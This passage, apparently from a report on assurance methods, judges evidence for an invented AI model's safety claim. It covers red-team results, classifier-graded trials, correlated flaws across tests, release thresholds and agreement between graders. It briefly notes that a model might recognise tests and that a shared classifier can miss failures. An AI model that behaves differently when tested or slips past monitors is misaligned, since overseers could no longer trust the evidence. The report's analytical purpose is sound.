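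| Public benchmark | Weak: the model may have trained on the questions | Weak: attackers won't use the same questions | Weak: too few questions for a 1-in-1,000 claim | Weak: outsiders wrote it, but the developer ran it |
| Monitoring | Strong | Moderate: real use, but only by paying customers | Weak: the developer sees only what the classifier catches | Weak |

The verdict is "unresolved". The developer's 3,000 clean trials come closest to supporting the claim, since 2,995 are enough to put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. But with so small a margin, the classifier would have to catch at least 99.8% of harmful answers. If it missed 23.6% of them, like the grader that Timm and colleagues checked, the trials would show only that the failure rate is below about 1.3 in 1,000. The requests also have to resemble what people will really try, and a determined attacker won't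 give up after one message.

The strengths of one result don't make up for the weaknesses of another. The red team was skilled, the trials used the current version and the monitoring covered real customers, but no skilled attackers have tested the current version. The developer needs that evidence most before opening the assistant to everyone. The red team's result can't provide it, because the retraining could have weakened the model's refusals.

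The claim isn't refuted either, because nobody has found a failure. Under R-BED, an unresolved claim about severe harm rules out a full release. A limited release is possible, but besides capping the number of users, the developer needs a safeguard outside the model that stops dangerous answers from reaching people, and evidence that the safeguard works.

GRADE reviewers who started this evidence at high might take off one level for bias and another for indirectness, which would leave it at low. In an Assurance 2.0 case, the lack of a red-team attack on the current version would be a defeater. Under either method, the remedy is to bring the red team back to attack the current version. The developer could also have specialists read all 3,000 answers, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each.

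### Turning the file into a probability

For a likelihood ratio, someone has to estimate how often an unsafe assistant would come through the developer's 3,000 trials with a clean result. If the requests were a fair sample of real attempts and the classifier missed nothing, the answer would be at most 5%. Since neither is true, suppose the answer is 30%, and that a safe assistant would get a clean result 95% of the time. A reader who started at even odds should then conclude:

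probability that the claim is true = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.30) = 76%

If an unsafe assistant would get a clean result 60% of the time, the same trials are worth much less:

probability that the claim is true = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60) = 61%

Nothing in the file shows whether 30% or 60% is closer to the truth. The result also depends on the starting odds. A reader who initially gave the claim a 20% chance would reach only 44%, even with the more favourable figure. A range reported with its assumptions is therefore better than a single percentage.

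### Results that share a flaw

The developer's trials, the benchmark and the monitoring all found no problems, but they all depend on the same classifier. If it can't recognise some kind of dangerous answer, all three will miss that kind. The results are therefore not independent, and multiplying their likelihood ratios would overstate the evidence for safety. With a ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.30 for each, multiplying would raise the probability that the system is safe from 50% to 97%.

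Suppose there is a 25% chance that an unsafe assistant's dangerous answers are of a kind the classifier can't recognise, in which case all three results come out clean. Otherwise, an unsafe assistant has a 1 in 15 chance of a clean result on each, independently. The probability of a clean result on any one of them is still 30%:

0.25 + 0.75 × 1/15 = 0.30

The probability of three clean results is hardly any lower:

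0.25 + 0.75 × (1/15)^3 ≈ 0.25

A safe assistant would get three clean results about 86% of the time (0.95^3), so the combined likelihood ratio is about 3.4. Starting from even odds, this raises the probability that the assistant is safe to 77%, compared with 76% after one clean result and 97% if we mistakenly multiply the three separate ratios.

Running more trials wouldn't help, because the classifier would still have the same blind spot. Mukundan and colleagues point out that if two explanations predict the same observations, more observations of the same kind can't show which is right. Here, either the assistant is safe or the classifier misses its failures. The developer could find out which by having people read the answers.

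Barrett and colleagues give a formula from Assurance 2.0 for how much a second result adds to a first:

increase in confidence = probability of the second result given the claim and the first result ÷ probability of the second result given the first result alone

A second result adds most when, even given the first, it would be surprising if the claim were false. After 3,000 clean trials, a clean benchmark graded by the same classifier would be unsurprising even if the claim were false. A clean report from skilled attackers who read the answers themselves would be more surprising in that case, so it adds more.

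The same mistake can make safeguards look stronger than they are. If one filter misses 10% of dangerous answers and another misses 20%, multiplying those rates implies that 2% get past both. Srivastava notes that without evidence that the filters fail independently, the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. It would be 10% if every dangerous answer that got past the better filter also got past the other.

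Results can share other flaws, such as the same set of prompts, weak elicitation or a model that recognises every test. A practical approach is to group the results by their most serious shared flaw and count each group roughly once. In the invented file, the three results that depend on the classifier form one group and the old red-team test forms the other.

### How much proof is enough?

The same evidence can justify one decision and not another, because mistakes differ in cost. A simple rule is to release a system only if:

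(1 − probability that it is safe) × harm if it is unsafe < benefit of release

Suppose a release is worth $1 million. If an unsafe system would do $3 million of harm, the developer needs to be more than 67% confident that it is safe. A confidence of 76% is enough and 61% isn't, so finding out which is right matters. If the harm would be $1 billion, the developer needs more than 99.9%. Both figures are far too low, so finding out which is right wouldn't change the decision. When evidence supports only a range of values, Mukundan and colleagues recommend checking whether the decision would be justified throughout that range.

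A rule based on average harm can allow too much risk of disaster. Srivastava doesn't accept a low expected loss as a reason to allow a prohibited or irreversible harm, and asks developers to examine a severe but plausible scenario separately. R-BED also classifies a danger by how bad it would be without safeguards, so a developer can't avoid the stricter rules by citing a filter.

Very high standards of proof may be impossible to meet. Barrett and colleagues multiplied the certainty of each part of an argument, and by that method a seven-part argument reaches 99.9% only if each part is about 99.99% certain. A developer can often do more by reducing the possible harm, for example by removing a dangerous tool, than by trying to prove the original system safe. Older industries have standards that set out how much rigour each level of danger requires, such as ISO 26262 for car electronics and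 DO-178C for aircraft software. Barrett and colleagues found no equivalent for advanced AI, so each developer decides for itself when it has done enough.

The stakes should affect the decision but not the grade. Alaga and colleagues partly combine the two, since their grades depend on whether a company's effort is proportionate to the danger. That makes sense for company policies, but if test results were graded this way, the same 3,000 trials could get an A for a homework helper and a D for a virology assistant, and readers couldn't tell whether the trials or the stakes had changed. Mukundan and colleagues separately assess how well the evidence supports a claim and how serious it would be to wrongly rely on it.

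### Do graders agree?

In a rubric from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Alaga and colleagues propose that experts grade safety policies from A to F on seven criteria, including credibility, robustness and transparency. They advise against combining these into an overall grade, because a policy with an F for credibility and robustness wouldn't deserve praise even if it got an A for everything else. They also warn that graders may score inconsistently, especially in the middle of the scale, and they don't report testing how often graders agree.

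In a similar task, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, had two people independently decide whether each of 16 companies had met each of 30 criteria. They agreed on 363 of the 480 yes-or-no answers, or 75.6%. If each rater said "yes" about as often as the final scores did (53%), they would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance, so their agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to vague wording in the companies' commitments and differences in how much detail the companies published.

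Other projects can't report how closely their raters agreed because of how they collected the scores. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues gave 780 scores to 12 companies' safety policies. One researcher scored each part first, and others reviewed the scores until few disagreements remained. The review probably removed some mistakes, but it doesn't show whether a second team starting afresh would have reached similar scores. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), a panel rated products from 1 to 10, but the researchers kept only the averages, so they couldn't calculate agreement.

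Even careful graders can rank companies differently because they are measuring different things. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the AI Lab Watch project gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues looked only at what the companies had promised in their policies, while AI Lab Watch considered their safety practices more broadly.

All of these projects graded companies, policies or products. Test results might be easier to grade, because the date and the version tested are matters of fact, or harder, because few people can judge whether a red team was good enough. Srivastava lists agreement between reviewers as an untested hypothesis for R-BED.

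Until someone measures it, two people should grade an important file separately before discussing it, and publish both sets of grades. They should also watch for the halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every score. A grader who trusts the outside red team in the invented file might mark its test as relevant, even though the team attacked a version that the developer has since replaced.
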